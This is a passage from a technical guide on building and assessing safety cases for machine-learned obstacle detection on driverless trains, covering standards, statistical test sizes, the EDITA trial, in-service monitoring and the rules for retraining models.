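The arrangement handles poor visibility without a separate judgement about the weather. In darkness or thick fog, the rails disappear from the image, the network provides no evidence, and the train slows down or stops. Snow on the rails would have the same effect, so trains in a cold country might stop too often.

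CLEARSY claims that safety then depends only on the controller and that nobody has to justify how the network works. The UIC's conference slides, *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (2025), suggest that this could make it possible to reach the highest safety levels. These statements come from the supplier and its client. In its 2026 account, CLEARSY calls the trial a demonstration of reliability but gives neither a miss probability nor the number of tests.

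The claim holds only if a path that passes the controller's rules is certain to be free, and the rules that CLEARSY names do not ensure this. Suppose a camera is three metres above the middle of a straight, level track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide stands midway between the rails, 300 metres ahead. The person hides a strip of ground that is widest at its far end, about 690 metres from the camera, where it measures 1.15 metres. The rails are 1.435 metres apart, so both remain visible along their whole length, and they pass the rules on parallelism, gauge and curvature even though a person is standing between them. To detect the person, the controller would also have to examine the surface between the rails, which brings back the problem of telling a person from a shadow or a patch of oil.

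The controller and the network also depend on the same camera. If the camera freezes and keeps delivering a picture of an empty track, both will accept it as evidence of a clear track. Conventional electronics can prevent this with time stamps and sequence numbers, but the fault tree has to include this failure.

With the same assumptions as before, the applicant can work out how good the controller has to be. Let $a$ be the probability that the controller accepts a wrong proposal. If the network proposes a free path for 4% of blocked tracks, and a blocked track occurs twice a day, the hazard rate is

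$$h = \frac{2}{24} \times 0.04 \times a,$$

so a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows $a$ to be at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 100,000 independent wrong proposals, without the controller accepting any of them. A mathematical proof can replace those tests for the question of whether the program applies its rules correctly. It cannot establish that the rules exclude every obstacle, and for that the applicant still needs a physical argument about what each kind of obstacle does to the image of the track.

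## Writing the safety case and having it assessed

By this stage the applicant has a system description, a scope of use, a safety target, test results and a fault tree. The safety case connects them to show that the train is acceptably safe, which none of them shows on its own. It starts from that claim and splits it into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can settle each.

EN 50129 prescribes the chapters of a safety case: a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. It contains no argument for a function whose behaviour comes from data, so the applicant has to build one. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has symbols for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. A small diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet, so an assessor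 can find the unfinished parts.

### From the top claim to the evidence

For a driverless regional train with a target of one miss per hundred obstacles, the claims below the top one might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The description covers everything the driver used to do | Task analysis, review by drivers | Judgement |
| The scope of use names every condition that affects the model | List of conditions, weather records, trial runs | Mostly judgement |
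| One miss per hundred obstacles is acceptable | Risk analysis, data on drivers | A number based on judgement |
| The test data represent the scope of use | Share of each condition in the data and in service | A number for named conditions, judgement for the rest |
| The labels are correct | Second inspection of a sample | A number |
| The perception subsystem misses fewer than 1% of obstacles in each main condition | 299 encounters without a miss per condition, on the service hardware | A number |
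| The control program and brakes act on every report | Fault tree, established railway standards | A number for hardware, a prescribed process for software |
| The train stops running automatically when it leaves its scope | Tests of sensors and monitors, operating rules | A number for named conditions, judgement for the rest |
| Operator and maintainer will respect the exported constraints | Maintenance plan, staffing, trials | Judgement |

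If the target is too strict to test directly, the applicant must also claim that redundant channels rarely miss the same obstacle. This claim is based mostly on judgement, so a stricter target can make the safety case depend less on measurement.

The figures hold only if the judgements around them are right. Let $x$ be the probability that one of these judgements is wrong, for example because the test data left out an important kind of obstacle. Let $p_0$ be the miss probability if they are all right and $p_{\text{bad}}$ the miss probability if one is not. The miss probability that an assessor should expect is

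$$p = (1-x)\,p_0 + x\,p_{\text{bad}}.$$

With $p_0$ = 1%, $p_{\text{bad}}$ = 50% and $x$ = 5%, the result is about 3.5%. If more testing shows that $p_0$ is only 0.1%, the result is still about 2.6%. Beyond a certain point, the applicant gains more by reducing the doubt about its assumptions than by running more tests of the same kind.

Nobody can measure $x$ precisely, but a rough estimate helps to decide where to spend money. Thomas and Conrad recommend writing the safety case in parallel with development and managing such uncertainties explicitly, so that they influence the choice of architecture and test methods. For example, if most of the doubt concerns unfamiliar lines, the builder should collect recordings from more lines before training a larger network. If the team writes the case after finishing the design, it can describe the uncertainties but can no longer use them to guide the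 design.

### The five pillars of safe.trAIn

Zeller describes the five "pillars" of the German safe.trAIn project's safety case for a driverless regional train. The developers follow processes tailored to learned perception. They build redundancy into the architecture to lower the miss rate. Experts in railways and in perception examine whether the system gives the right answers for the right reasons. Test teams use real and simulated data until they reach a defined level of coverage. Monitors check the system while it runs.

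In the project's approach, the pillars are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, a learned model needs stricter monitoring in service than a conventional system because its behaviour is less certain. This is sensible, since no single kind of evidence is sufficient. However, the project gives no rule for how much monitoring makes up for how much missing understanding, so the balance is a judgement that the assessment body has to accept or reject.

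Some compensations are also weaker than they look. The project's monitor for unknown objects stores typical features of each kind of object in the scope of use and flags anything in the image that matches none of them. In a demonstration it correctly flagged a shopping cart and a signal box. A shopping cart on the track is dangerous, but a signal box beside the track is a normal part of the railway that this setup had left off its list of known objects. The monitor therefore makes up for an incomplete list of dangerous objects only if the list of harmless ones is nearly complete.

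### A checklist of AI safety concerns

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies a method that safe.trAIn developed to one component of the train. The method starts from a list of known problems with learned models, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. The team breaks each problem down into goals for the particular system and writes requirements that an assessor can check with a yes or no. It then takes measurements and applies countermeasures until every requirement is met.

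The example uses a track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. Schnitzer and colleagues derive ten requirements from three concerns.

Five of them deal with labels. The labelling process must follow quality guidelines, labellers must pass a test on those guidelines, and an inspector must review more than $x$% of the labels. Software searches for suspicious labels, which people then correct or remove. The team also trains the same kind of network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately wrong ones, and compares the results to see how much damage wrong labels do. The findings apply to the network on the train only if the developers trained it in the same way.

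If the team uses simulated images, the detector must perform about equally well on those and on real ones. Because this result depends heavily on which images the team compares, Schnitzer and colleagues also require the activity inside the network to be similar for both kinds of image.

The robustness requirements cover noise, bad light, dust or drops on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and shifts in the image. Engineers test each condition separately and search for unlisted weaknesses. Deliberate attacks on the images are excluded because they were rated very unlikely in the project's risk analysis. An assessor has to decide whether that argument also holds for a large fleet in public service.

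Seven of the ten requirements contain a numerical threshold, and the example leaves all seven blank. Schnitzer and colleagues say that experts in safety, AI and railways must set the values together, and warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence. Choosing each value requires judgement, so passing a threshold is less objective than it may look.

One of the scores in the example shows how much depends on this choice. The usual measure for a track detector is intersection over union, which divides the area where the predicted and true tracks overlap by the total area that either covers. Distant track takes up very little of the image. On a straight, level line, the share of the track's pixels that lie beyond a distance $Z$ is

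$$\left(\frac{z_0}{Z}\right)^2,$$

where $z_0$ is the distance to the nearest visible piece of track. If $z_0$ is 10 metres, only 0.11% of the pixels lie beyond 300 metres. A detector that loses the track completely at 300 metres can still score 0.999. But a train at 80 km/h may need almost 400 metres to stop, so it could not tell in time whether a person 350 metres ahead was on its track. A threshold of 0.95 would look strict and miss the problem. The team would have to measure the score separately for each range of distances.

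### Lessons from the driverless regional train

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, by the Siemens engineers Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), reports how far the project got with all 22 concerns. The project created an example safety case and had it assessed, but the case covered only certain functions and AI-specific aspects, not a complete train.

Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods adequate for 17 concerns. Measurements can deal with most problems of data and training. Others, such as a poor choice of model or an untrustworthy source of data, need documents and reviews. Zeller and Schnitzer also dismiss one concern, that the meaning of the objects might change, on the grounds that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train. A builder whose model also reads signals could not dismiss this concern so easily, since railways introduce new signals.

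The project could not show that it had controlled the remaining four:

- For the gap between simulated and real data, the engineers had a theoretical argument but knew of no publication that demonstrated a solution.
- For rare and difficult situations, the project lacked a way to find them all and a reliable detector for unfamiliar scenes in service.
- It did not address the model's uncertainty about its own answers.
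- Methods exist for noticing that the incoming data have changed over time, but the project had not applied them to its train.

These gaps affect other parts of the argument. Schnitzer and colleagues test robustness against fog or glare by altering real images, and acknowledge that engineers must justify how well the altered images match reality. If a team tests robustness this way, a concern counted as covered depends on one that is still open. An assessor should trace such dependencies as well as count the completed rows.

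Completing the list would not prove safety either. Zeller and Schnitzer say that such lists may be incomplete, and recommend extending them when a project reveals new problems. The method removes only known reasons for distrust, so it is useful alongside the measured miss probability but is a poor substitute for it.

### Three levels of argument

The French research institute Railenium divides the same work into three levels. Its method for autonomous trains, which Thomas and Conrad summarise, assigns safety activities to the train, to systems that contain machine learning (including the perception system), and to the learned software component. EPSF's position makes the same distinction between the system, the perception subsystem and the learned model.

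The levels help an assessor check that each claim uses the right kind of evidence. A hazard rate per hour belongs at the train level, because it depends on the brakes, the speed and the line. A miss probability per encounter belongs at the level of the perception subsystem, which combines sensors and successive images. Label quality and accuracy per image belong at the level of the learned model.

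Mistakes are likely when results pass from one level to the next. A software team may report that its model finds 99% of people, meaning 99% of those in single images. If the team responsible for the train then enters 1% into the fault tree as the probability of missing a person per encounter, the result is wrong even though both teams worked carefully. The safety case should therefore state the unit and conditions of every figure that one team passes to another.

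### What other industries' standards add

EN 50716, the 2023 railway software standard, discusses the challenges of AI only in general terms, in an annex. According to Thomas and Conrad, it gives no guidance on when and within what limits a developer may use AI, or how to certify it. EN 50129 describes how to argue that electronics are safe even though they can fail, but it has no method for showing that a set of images is representative of a railway line.

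AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, divides assurance work into six stages, from defining the role of the learned component to integrating it into the system. For each stage, it provides a pattern of claims and evidence for a team to fill in. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that AMLAS remains generic because it does not assume particular weaknesses of AI. They cite a case study that applied it to a car's pedestrian detector. Even with a very restricted scope of use, the argument became huge, and it was unclear whether it was complete.

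ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles published in December 2024, covers the choice of AI approach, the data, the safety analysis, and verification and validation. It addresses hardware faults, development errors and "output insufficiencies", where the model gives a bad answer although nothing is broken. The railway standards do not cover output insufficiencies. Zeller and Schnitzer note that ISO/PAS 8800 does not state which AI safety requirements a system must meet.

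ANSI/UL 4600, the American standard that Gleirscher and colleagues used for their obstacle detector, is organised around the safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning, but does not set a pass mark. It also requires indicators that show, once the system is in service, whether the case's assumptions still hold.

An applicant can use all three, for example AMLAS for the argument about the model, ISO/PAS 8800 for the data and UL 4600 to check for forgotten topics. None of them provides an acceptable miss probability for a railway, and the applicant must still justify their use to the assessment body.

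Newer standards have not yet filled the gap. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) and Thomas and Conrad (2025) found no railway standard with requirements for learned perception. The German specification for measuring drivers' performance, published in July 2025, helps with the target but not with the model. International and European committees are working on guidance that connects AI development with functional safety, the discipline of making safety electronics dependable. ED-324, an aviation process standard for AI, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by early 2025.

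Aviation researchers have also proposed "overarching properties" as an alternative to detailed standards. The developer has to show that the intended behaviour is right, that the product behaves as intended, and that anything else it does is harmless. The last property is well suited to learned models, because training often produces unintended behaviour, such as recognising a signal by its gantry.

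The safety case must also justify the software tools. Railway software standards require evidence about compilers, because a faulty compiler can introduce errors into correct code. Training software plays a similar role for a learned model, since it produces the parameters. According to a 2020 ISO/IEC report quoted by Zeller, the AI frameworks then available were not qualified for developing safety-related systems. EPSF asks whether the programming languages are robust enough. An applicant could argue that testing the finished model removes the need to trust the training software, but this argument does not cover the program that runs the model on the train.

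### Certifying a part without authorising it

EPSF refuses to authorise a learned component separately but requires the subsystem containing it to be "certifiable". These positions are compatible because authorisation is a legal decision about the whole system, whereas "certifiable" only describes evidence that can support the system's safety demonstration.

A supplier can already obtain a certificate for the onboard unit of the European Train Control System, because the technical specifications define what the unit must do. The train still needs its own authorisation, but nobody has to examine the unit from scratch. Learned perception has no such specification, so there is nothing to certify it against.

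EPSF does not say who would certify the subsystem. Its bibliography includes a 2021 standard from LNE, the French national testing laboratory, for certifying a company's processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI. Such a certificate would support the claim that the developers worked properly, but not a claim about the subsystem's miss probability. For now, the nearest equivalent to a product certificate is probably an independent assessor's report on the subsystem's own safety case.

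Such a report fits within EN 50129, which distinguishes between safety cases for a generic product, a generic application (a class of uses) and a specific application. The safety case for a generic product ends with conditions that every user of the product must meet.

Under the common safety method, once a system or part of one has been accepted, another assessment body also may not call the earlier report into question when it assesses the same system again. To reuse the earlier acceptance, the applicant must show that the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same and that equivalent acceptance criteria apply. It is uncertain whether this holds for a camera that moves to another train on another line.

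### One generic assessment or a new one for each train

A generic assessment lets a supplier pay once for a thorough examination by people who understand machine learning. If five train builders each hire an assessment body, all five bodies have to find such people, and each has less time for the examination. Separate assessments may also reach different conclusions about the same neural network.

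Builders may wrongly assume that the generic report's findings apply to their own train. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles from a camera three metres above the rails may miss more behind a tinted windscreen. The supplier also cannot know which errors are harmless, because that depends on how each train reacts to them. Any flaw not found in the generic assessment will be present in every train that uses the product.

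The conditions of use have to be precise enough to prevent misuse. A supplier might specify the height and angle of the camera, the type of glass in front of it, the computer, the maximum speed, the minimum deceleration, the weather, and which classes of object the train may treat alike. A condition such as "suitable installation" would be useless because no assessor could show that a builder had violated it.

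Each builder can then check the installation with a smaller test. Suppose five builders want to use a subsystem with a target miss probability of 1%. If each repeats the full test, they need 1,495 encounters in total, all without a miss. If the supplier does the full test once and each builder adds 59 encounters, the total falls to 594. Completing the 59 encounters without a miss shows with 95% confidence that the miss probability on that train is below 5%. This is weaker evidence than the full test provides, but the smaller test would probably reveal a badly mounted camera. The detector must be considerably better than its target for this to work, since one with a true miss probability of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing the 59-encounter test.

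A generic assessment is therefore better for whatever stays the same from one train to the next, such as the training data, the labels, the choice of network and the timing on the computer. The reaction to each report, the stopping distance, the fallback modes, the frequency of obstacles and the staff's work need a new assessment for each train. The scope of use belongs in both assessments, because the supplier states what it has tested and the builder must show that its train stays within those limits.

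### Who can judge the case

EPSF wants the file to describe two reviews, one inside the project and one by the independent assessment body. An internal reviewer can catch problems while they are still easy to correct. The assessment body is more detached from the project, but it sees only what the applicant provides unless it asks for more.

The common safety method requires the assessment body to have all the competences relevant to the parts of the railway that a change affects. An assessment body without machine-learning expertise should therefore either hire someone who has it or decline the work. Accreditation does not guarantee this expertise, because it refers to areas of the railway system, and a specialist in train control may never have examined a training set.

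Few people know both railway safety and machine learning. To develop its position, EPSF consulted a university laboratory in Compiègne, a research project on dependable machine learning, the software company Numalis and several departments of the railway company SNCF. This is a reasonable way for an authority without in-house expertise to learn, but SNCF is also a likely user of such trains. An assessment body that borrows experts from the same small community has to make sure they did not help to develop the product.

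An assessment team needs the same mixture of railway, safety and AI expertise as the team that sets the thresholds. A machine-learning specialist may notice that test images resemble the training images too closely but accept a fallback that leaves passengers in a tunnel, while a railway engineer might reject that fallback but miss the problem with the images.

The authority can still do useful checks without such specialists. For example, an official with no knowledge of neural networks can compare the list of claimed conditions with the list of tested ones.

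### Signs of a weak case

Perhaps the most common weakness in a safety case is a claim that is wider than the tests behind it. Suppose the applicant claims day and night operation, but its test log contains only 12 encounters at night, all successful. That result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss probability of up to 22%. An assessor should ask for the number of encounters behind each condition in the scope of use, and should not let the applicant claim any condition with no encounters.

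Assessors can also find problems by checking dates and version numbers. Meeting a threshold proves little if the team approved it after seeing the results. If the parameters in the test report differ from those in the delivered software, the report describes a different model. A digital fingerprint of the parameter file makes this easy to check.

Expert judgements need the same discipline. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that at least $n$ independent experts should review and approve the choice of model. The assessor should be able to find out who they were, what they examined and whether anybody disagreed, because expert judgement without names or reasons is not evidence.

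An assessor should also be suspicious of a file that reports no failures. Every team that trains a perception model finds situations in which the model performs badly. A good file describes these situations and explains what the developers changed or excluded from the scope as a result. If a file describes none, the team probably did not look hard enough or decided not to report them.

An assessor can often resolve a doubt most quickly by asking for a small new test. The assessor might choose ten places on the line, a type of clothing and a time of day without telling the developers in advance. Ten encounters prove little statistically, but a detector with a true miss probability of 1% would have only about a 0.4% chance of missing two or more of them.

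### What authorities have approved so far

EPSF appears to be unusual in having published detailed conditions for learned perception. The European Union Agency for Railways, the German Federal Railway Authority and Britain's Office of Rail and Road do not seem to have issued a comparable position. The research centre attached to the German authority published the ATO-RISK study on safety targets, but the study does not bind the authority. The European Union Agency for Railways hosts slides by the Czech signalling company AŽD, *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (2026), but they are not the agency's own position.

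AŽD's experimental railcar EDITA is the closest European example of a passenger train with machine-learned perception. AŽD's *Technological revolution on the railway* (2025) presents it as Europe's first autonomous train with passengers in real operation and claims that the technology is completely ready. The same announcement says that a driver would stay on board for the first runs because the legislation for regular autonomous operation still had to be written. Later, AŽD plans to have the driver supervise from a remote workplace with an emergency stop button.

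The legal situation had not changed by the time of a later E15 interview, *Strojvedoucí na regionálních tratích může nahradit technologie*. An AŽD manager said that a driver was still on board as a supervisor and that the technology was ahead of the law. The Czech Rail Authority leads a working group on the conditions for operating such systems, and the manager expected legislation to take a fairly long time.

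There seems to be no public formal decision approving EDITA's learned perception as a replacement for the driver. AŽD can evidently carry passengers on one line with a driver on board. The driver watches the track, so the train's safety does not have to depend on the perception subsystem. Press reports can obscure this. Lupa.cz's *AŽD zkouší Starlink jako satelitní zálohu pro autonomní vlaky*, for example, describes GoA3 as operation under a driver's supervision, although GoA3 trains by definition have no driver.

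*The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which cabinets on the railcar hold prototypes of the driving and positioning modules. The partners used interim solutions where the European project's specifications had gaps, including in the integration of perception. The conventional train control system remains unchanged, and an additional layer lets the new functions impose speed restrictions or react to obstacles. This limits how much established equipment must be proved safe again, but the conventional system cannot stop the train for an obstacle that the perception subsystem has missed.

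Gurnik and colleagues derived their tests from more than 20 use cases. In one, the perception system detects an obstacle, the driving module starts to brake and the train stops. Such a test can show that the modules work together and that the train reacts correctly to a detection. It does not measure how often detection fails, so a safety case would need a separate statistical test.

The passenger runs add some useful evidence about false alarms. AŽD announced three return trips a day on 23 days in 2025 on a 24-kilometre line, or about 3,300 kilometres in total. The company later reported more than 3,000 kilometres between April and early October, with no faults in the software or control, and stops only for real obstacles such as sheep, a hare and a doe. If there were no needless stops in 3,000 kilometres, the true rate is probably below one per 1,000 kilometres.

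The evidence about misses depends on how many obstacles the train met. Even if it met 20 that required a reaction and detected them all, the miss probability could be almost 14%. The runs took place outside winter, and the last scheduled departure was at 5:20 p.m. A safety case based on them could not cover snow, darkness or lines with features that this one lacks.

For a driverless version that runs only in the Czech Republic, AŽD could apply to the Czech Rail Authority or to the European Union Agency for Railways. The project also includes trackside obstacle detection at a level crossing, and the train receives data from trackside sensors over a private radio network. If the train relied on a trackside detector instead of its own cameras, its safety case would depend on a fixed installation that needs a separate authorisation. Both safety cases would then have to state what each system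 requires of the other, including what the train does when the radio link fails.

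## Keeping the authorisation valid in service

A safety case describes the train, the line and the learned model as they were when the applicant tested them, and all three can change afterwards. EPSF regards an accuracy figure as valid only while the training data match what the sensors deliver. It therefore wants the applicant to monitor accuracy in service and to explain in the file how it will detect a mismatch. For incidents, EPSF also requires that investigators can reproduce what the perception subsystem did, and that anyone who has to judge its output has the skills and tools to do so.

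### How accuracy declines while the model stays the same

A network's inputs can change in service, even though its parameters do not wear out. EPSF mentions ageing sensors, replacement sensors with a different sensitivity, and a windscreen whose colour changes in front of the camera. The railway can change too, for instance when the infrastructure manager puts up a signal gantry that looks unlike anything in the training data.

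Counting missed obstacles is far too slow to detect any of this. The example fleet of 100 trains meets 50 obstacles a year, so at a miss probability of 1% it misses one every two years on average. If the probability doubled, the fleet would miss one a year, and the operator would need many years to distinguish the increase from chance.

Signals give a much faster indication because the map shows where they are. Suppose each train passes 300 signals a day and its model misses one in a thousand. The fleet then logs about 30 misses a day, and a doubling to 60 is obvious by the next morning. A single train logs about nine a month, so its operator could detect a doubling caused by that train's own windscreen after about a month. The distance at which the model first reports each signal should reveal a decline even earlier.

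This only measures how well the model finds signals. A dirty lens affects the detection of both signals and people, but a model can keep detecting signals perfectly while it fails to detect people riding electric scooters, who were rare when the developers collected their images. An operator could also place a dummy beside the depot exit and check that every departing train detects it, which would test the camera daily but always with the same scene.

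### Why the model has to stop learning

To reproduce an event, investigators need the subsystem as it was at the time and the data it received. EPSF concludes for now that learning must stop when the model enters service, but it lists as an open question whether this is necessary and sufficient.

The stronger reason for freezing a model's parameters is to keep the accuracy demonstration valid. If 100 trains kept learning from their own journeys, there would soon be 100 different models, and the test report would describe none of them. Freezing is not strictly necessary for reproducing a model's outputs, because a train could save a copy of its parameters every time they changed.

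Reproducing a detector's output after an event takes more than frozen parameters. Many detectors combine several successive images, so their output depends on data stored a few seconds earlier, and a replay has to start before the event. It also has to use the same software version, and it should run on the same type of computer because rounding can differ. Storing a digital fingerprint of the parameter file in each recording would let investigators confirm which model was on board.

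### Where to record the data

EPSF wants the applicant to justify the point at which the train records its data, because processing before that point cannot be replayed. The volumes below assume one eight-megapixel camera running at ten frames per second and a model that receives an image reduced to one megapixel.

| Recorded data | Volume per hour | What an investigator can establish | What remains unknown |
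|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 432 GB | Whether the sensor captured the obstacle, and what each later step did with it | Whether the onboard computer made an error that day |
| Partly processed data | Between the other two | What the remaining steps did | Whether an earlier step removed the obstacle |
| Model input | 108 GB | Whether the model fails on exactly this input | Whether cropping or brightness correction removed the obstacle |
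| Reports with their times | About 7 MB | What the subsystem reported, and when | Why |

The reports take up almost no space and should be stored with any of the other recordings. Suppose a train has hit a person and the log contains no obstacle report. If the person appears in the raw image but not in the model input, the processing in between is at fault. If the person appears in the model input and the replay also produces no report, the model failed to detect them. If the replay does produce a report, the likely cause is a hardware fault or a computer too overloaded to deliver the result in time.

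Raw data are the most useful, but each camera on a train running 16 hours a day would produce almost 7 terabytes daily. Ordinary video compression would greatly reduce this, but it alters the pixels, so a model might detect a faint figure in the compressed version that it missed in the original, or the reverse. One solution is to store the exact model input for longer and only the last half hour of raw data, unless a trigger makes the recorder keep them.

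For secure storage, EPSF points to the juridical recording unit, the protected recorder that trains with the European Train Control System already carry. That unit records messages, speeds and driver actions, which produce far less data than video.

### Who has to judge an output, and how quickly

EPSF separates three situations, mainly by the time available.

Specialists conducting a later inquiry can take weeks and hire outside experts. Their team might belong to the operator, EPSF or, after the most serious accidents, the French accident investigation bureau, BEA-TT. At least one member should understand machine learning. The same arrangement works for routine monitoring and audits.

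Immediately after an accident, somebody has to decide whether to suspend all identical equipment. A small team must quickly find out whether the model caused the accident, or at least whether there is reason to suspect that it did. Boucault and colleagues note that the team can rely only on its own skills and the tools at hand, and they allow it to answer that the output is "in doubt".

Even a model that meets its target will occasionally miss an obstacle, so one miss does not prove that anything has changed. In the example fleet, two misses in the same month would be much more alarming, because if the miss probability is 1%, chance alone would produce them in about one month in 1,200. The scene also matters, because if a replay shows that the model overlooked an adult on straight track at noon, it may do the same on other trains that afternoon.

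The operator should agree on the rules for suspension before the first train runs. After an accident in darkness, for example, it could withdraw automatic running only in darkness while the team continues its work. It also needs a list of everything that uses the same parameters. If the supplier has sold the same network for level crossings, the infrastructure manager has to make its own decision about them, but may not know that a train accident concerns its equipment.

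The third situation is live use, in which the model advises a person who has seconds or minutes to accept or reject an output.

### Explaining a single result

In all three situations, EPSF asks for local explicability, meaning that people can understand why the model gave a particular result. This is narrower and more feasible than explaining how the whole model works.

An investigator might cover parts of the recorded image one at a time to see which ones affect the model's output. When the model has missed something, it often helps to alter the image until the model detects it. If brightening a missed person's coat by a fifth is enough, low contrast probably contributed to the miss.

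Such an explanation applies to one image and does not show how many other people the model would miss. Even if it sounds convincing, it may be wrong, because brightening the coat also changes its outline against the background. The team should treat it as a hypothesis and test it, for example on 50 new encounters with people in dark coats.

EPSF wants investigators to find root causes, including which safety barriers failed and why. For a learned model, the root cause may be that the training data contained only three people in dark rainwear. Investigators can establish this only if the supplier has kept the training data and training records, so the supplier may need to keep them for as long as the trains run.

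### Finding the obstacles that the model missed

French railway companies and infrastructure managers must notify EPSF of safety events, and its database grows by more than 20,000 events a year. This system works only if somebody notices the event. A driver who has run over a branch or narrowly missed a person can report it, but on a train without a driver, a missed obstacle may leave no record. The recorder would then overwrite the images that investigators need.

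Late detections are the easiest errors to find afterwards. A person the model misses at 400 metres fills much more of the image at 50 metres, where the model may detect them. A program can find these cases by searching the log for first detections inside the braking distance. A larger model at the depot, which does not have to run in real time, can search the stored images for other misses, although it may share some of the onboard model's weaknesses.

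A train can detect that it has hit something. The driverless metro in Nuremberg has a bracket just above the track that folds back when an object strikes it, which shows only that there was a collision. In *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from vibration that wheels had run over an object. They fitted 42 sensors to an empty freight wagon and let it roll over steel pieces, roof tiles, wood and animal bones at 5, 10 and 15 km/h. They compared 60 of these events with 96 from normal running, such as passing over switches.

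Only the acceleration sensors proved useful. The microphones picked up other trains, and the laser sensors aimed at the rail sometimes reacted more strongly when there was no object than when there was one. The researchers then compared a neural network with two simpler threshold methods, testing each on one acceleration sensor at a time.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst sensor | Best sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
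| Neural network | 99.6% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Thresholds | 85.3% | 77.5% | 92.3% |
| Thresholds adjusted for speed | 88.6% | 77.6% | 97.2% |

Sensors on the wheelset bearings worked best, and those on the wagon body worst because the suspension damps the vibration.

The network's figures are less certain than they look. The researchers set aside 30% of the data for testing, which would be about 18 objects and 29 normal events. Even if the network made no errors on these, it could still miss up to 15% of objects and raise a false alarm at nearly every tenth switch. A single error among the 47 events would lower the accuracy to 97.9%, so the reported minimum of 98.7% must have been calculated some other way. The wagon also crossed each object twice at each speed, and a random split can put one run in the training data and a nearly identical run in the test data.

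Herrmann and colleagues warn that the network may have overfitted to peculiarities of these few runs. They also point out that vibrations may differ at higher speeds and that objects pushed aside remain difficult to detect. In the test, a console held each object on the rail. The front of a train will often throw a person clear of the wheels, so a train would need an impact sensor at the front as well.

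Even an imperfect contact detector would be valuable as a trigger. When it registers a blow and the perception subsystem has reported nothing, the train can save the raw data and alert the control centre. Counting these events would still understate how often the subsystem misses people. If a model misses ten people and four of them step off the track in time, a contact sensor cannot detect those four misses, which an operator would want as a warning before somebody dies.

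### Taking a retrained model through the rules

Suppose the infrastructure manager introduces a new gantry, the model reads its signals poorly, and the train builder retrains the model with new images. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* (2018) determines what the builder must do before the trains can use the retrained model.

The Regulation exempts maintenance work that replaces a component with another of identical function and performance. A new camera of the same model would normally qualify. A camera with a different sensitivity may serve a human viewer equally well, but it changes the input to the network, so a workshop should not treat the replacement as routine. New network parameters do not qualify either, because they are meant to change performance.

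All other changes belong in one of four categories.

| Category | Kind of change | Could it include a retraining? | Duty of the company that holds the type authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | No deviation from the technical files | Hardly, since the new model needs new test reports | None towards the authority |
| (b) | Deviation from the files, but no effect on the basic design characteristics and no ground for a new authorisation | Yes, if it cannot lower the overall safety level | Update the files and keep them available |
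| (c) | Change to the basic design characteristics, but no ground for a new authorisation | Yes, if it also changes a registered characteristic | Also create a new version of the type and send the details to the authority, which registers it |
| (d) | Ground for a new authorisation | Yes, if it may lower the overall safety level | Apply for a new authorisation |

The company managing the change chooses the category. According to the European Union Agency for Railways, the authority should not assess this choice, or agree or disagree with it. The exception is when a company that does not hold the type authorisation makes a category (b) or (c) change to existing vehicles, such as an operator that has another supplier retrain the model. That company must notify the authority, which has four months to demand an application if the category is wrong or the evidence is insufficient. A builder that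 holds the authorisation and chooses (b) can therefore install new parameters across the fleet without the authority seeing them first.

When a model is retrained, the choice usually depends on whether the overall safety level "may be adversely affected". The European Union Agency for Railways advises companies to compare the risk assessments from before and after the change, looking for new hazards and different safety measures. It adds that a change can require a new authorisation on this ground even if it alters no basic design characteristic.

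An adverse effect is hard to rule out with a learned model. Suppose the old model missed 0.1% of obstacles and passed a test of 299 encounters. A retrained model that misses 0.5%, five times as many, still has a 22% chance of passing the same test. On a strict reading, almost any retraining would belong in (d) because it might lower safety. A more lenient reading would place retraining in (b) as long as the new model meets the original target.

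UNIFE (2026), the association of European rail suppliers, complains that companies and authorities interpret "overall safety level" differently even for conventional changes. It proposes requiring a new authorisation only if a change is both safety-relevant and significant under the common safety method. The criteria for significance include the consequences of a failure, the novelty of the change and how well the company can monitor it afterwards. A retrained obstacle detector could easily be significant because of the consequences of a failure and the difficulty of monitoring it, so it might still need a new authorisation under this proposal.

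Companies cannot avoid an authorisation by dividing a large change into small ones, because the European Union Agency for Railways counts all changes since the last authorisation together. This matters for models that a builder retrains often. If each of ten retrainings raises the miss probability by 10%, each step looks minor, but the last model misses 2.6 times as many obstacles as the authorised one.

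### Which evidence the builder can reuse

The assessment for a new authorisation covers only the changed parts and their interfaces with the rest of the train, so assessors need not re-examine unrelated parts such as the doors. Within the perception subsystem, however, retraining can alter every parameter, and a model that has learned to recognise a new gantry may have become worse at something unrelated.

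| Evidence | Retrained model, same camera | Retrained model, new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety target | Reuse if the outputs and reactions are the same | Reuse on the same condition |
| Recorded test encounters | Replay them and add the new gantry | Record new ones |
| Miss probability in each condition | Measure again | Measure again |
| Timing on the onboard computer | Measure again | Measure again |
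| Independence of redundant channels | Check again | Check again |
| Control program and brakes | Reuse | Reuse |

Testing a retrained model on recordings takes much less time than the first authorisation, because a computer can replay 299 recorded encounters in hours. As in the first test, the recordings must stay out of the training data, and the assessment body needs a fresh set from time to time.

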